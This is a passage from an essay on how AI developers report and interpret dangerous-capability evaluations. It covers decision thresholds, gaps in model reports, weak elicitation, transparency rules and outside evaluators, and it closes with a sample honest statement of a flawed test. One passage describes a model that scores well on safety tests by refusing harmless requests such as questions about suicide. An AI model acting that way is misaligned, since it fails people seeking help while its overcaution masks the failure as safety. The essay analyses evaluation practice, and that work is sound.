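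"Cannot rule out" is also too vague to use in the decision rule. Taken literally, it applies to almost every model, because no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave warnings of this type in 2025, and that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. At a ratio of one to ten, safeguards are clearly justified if the developer means there is a 40% chance that the model is capable, but not if it means 3%. A rough probability range would be much more useful to readers.

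Excessive caution wastes computing power and delays model releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, slow model releases. It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

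Restricting access to a model also limits its beneficial uses. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. It had also helped them develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown.

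These figures support arguments both for and against wider access. Defenders without access have to wait for a tool that could help them fix such flaws, but an attacker with access could use the exploits. Vetted access is a reasonable compromise, and OpenAI planned to extend it within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work.

A model can also get a good safety score by being overcautious. One that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail people who need help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic advises measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Without the rate of rejected harmless requests, a developer can't estimate *C*.

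### What company reports leave out

Outsiders can check a decision like this only if the developer explains how it got from the results to the conclusion. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly do not support the companies' claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explain why the results indicate safety, when the models often seem to perform well on the tests.

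Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's o3. The company reported four biology evaluations. It described the first as nearly saturated, meaning that o3 scored close to the maximum, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why these scores fell short of that level. Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. For example, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

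Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models through weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. On a set of similar tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that METR had earlier scored at 0.51. Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. Anthropic also pointed out that its score and METR's may not be directly comparable.

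If he is right, the reports give readers little reason to lower their estimate of the danger, but this is not evidence that the models are dangerous. He accepted, for example, that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the complaint easier to test in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what reports on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. Their checklist covers how the test relates to a threat, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, how well the model and people did on it, and how the developer interpreted the results. They want reports to give governments and outside experts enough evidence to avoid both too much and too little caution. If details could help an attacker, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

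Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. The missing items included example questions. They also included full details of elicitation, which are needed to estimate the chance of an inadequate harness, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, which are needed to apply a decision rule.

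Two of Reed and colleagues' examples show how an omission can change what a score means. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although on one test the experts had faced a harder format. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a virology test with one correct option per question, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, where a question can have several correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

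The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, all more detailed than most. The people who judged them had helped write the standard, though they worked from written criteria and asked the companies for corrections. A report can also meet the standard even if the test it describes was poor, because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and what access they had. Scores on the nine items, each rated from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), averaged 0.86. They were lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and for how the developer chose and paid them (0.15). These gaps matter because limited access is a common cause of weak elicitation, and a paid evaluator may be reluctant to report that a result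 is unreliable.

### What has changed since 2025

The rules have become stricter. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will affect AI governance well beyond California. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which should make the step from results to conclusion more explicit.

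Outside evaluators also have more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Depending on the project, the four firms can use unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. They will publish reports, but as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, access helps readers only if it leads to results they can use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

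The central complaint persists despite these changes. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are planning for auditors before agreeing on what those auditors would audit. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a statement that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation", with a vague method and only internal testers. Readers can't tell what result would have led to a different statement.

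Gaps are also common outside safety testing. *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool that collects more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and finds systematic omissions.

More documents will not necessarily help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that safety cases once showed that the people behind them understood the system, but that this understanding is less certain when people work under time pressure and AI writes part of the text. It proposes that decision-makers sign a statement listing what they understand, what they don't, and whether those gaps matter. For a flawed test, the gaps would include any unresolved doubts.

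### A model statement of a flawed result

A developer can report a flawed result honestly in less than a page. The following statement uses the numbers from the cyber example. A real one would also name the model version, describe the harness and say where outsiders can examine the transcripts.

> We tested whether this model could carry out a specified cyberattack with the prompting and tools that a determined attacker would use, and it failed. We think there is a 40% chance that our harness was inadequate, with a plausible range of 20% to 60%. A poor harness can hide an ability but cannot create one, so this flaw weakens the failure as evidence that the model is incapable. The result lowered our estimate of the chance that the model is capable from 30% to 16%, or to between 10% and 20% across our range for the harness. Someone who started at 10% would now be at about 5%. We decided before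 the test to add safeguards if our estimate exceeded 10%, because we estimate that they cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, including losses to the public. We are therefore adding them, although we have not found that the model is capable of the attack. Another team will repeat the test with a harness that has already worked on similar tasks. If that harness is adequate and the model fails again, the chance will fall to about 2% and we will remove the safeguards. If the model passes, the chance will rise to about 89% and we will keep them.
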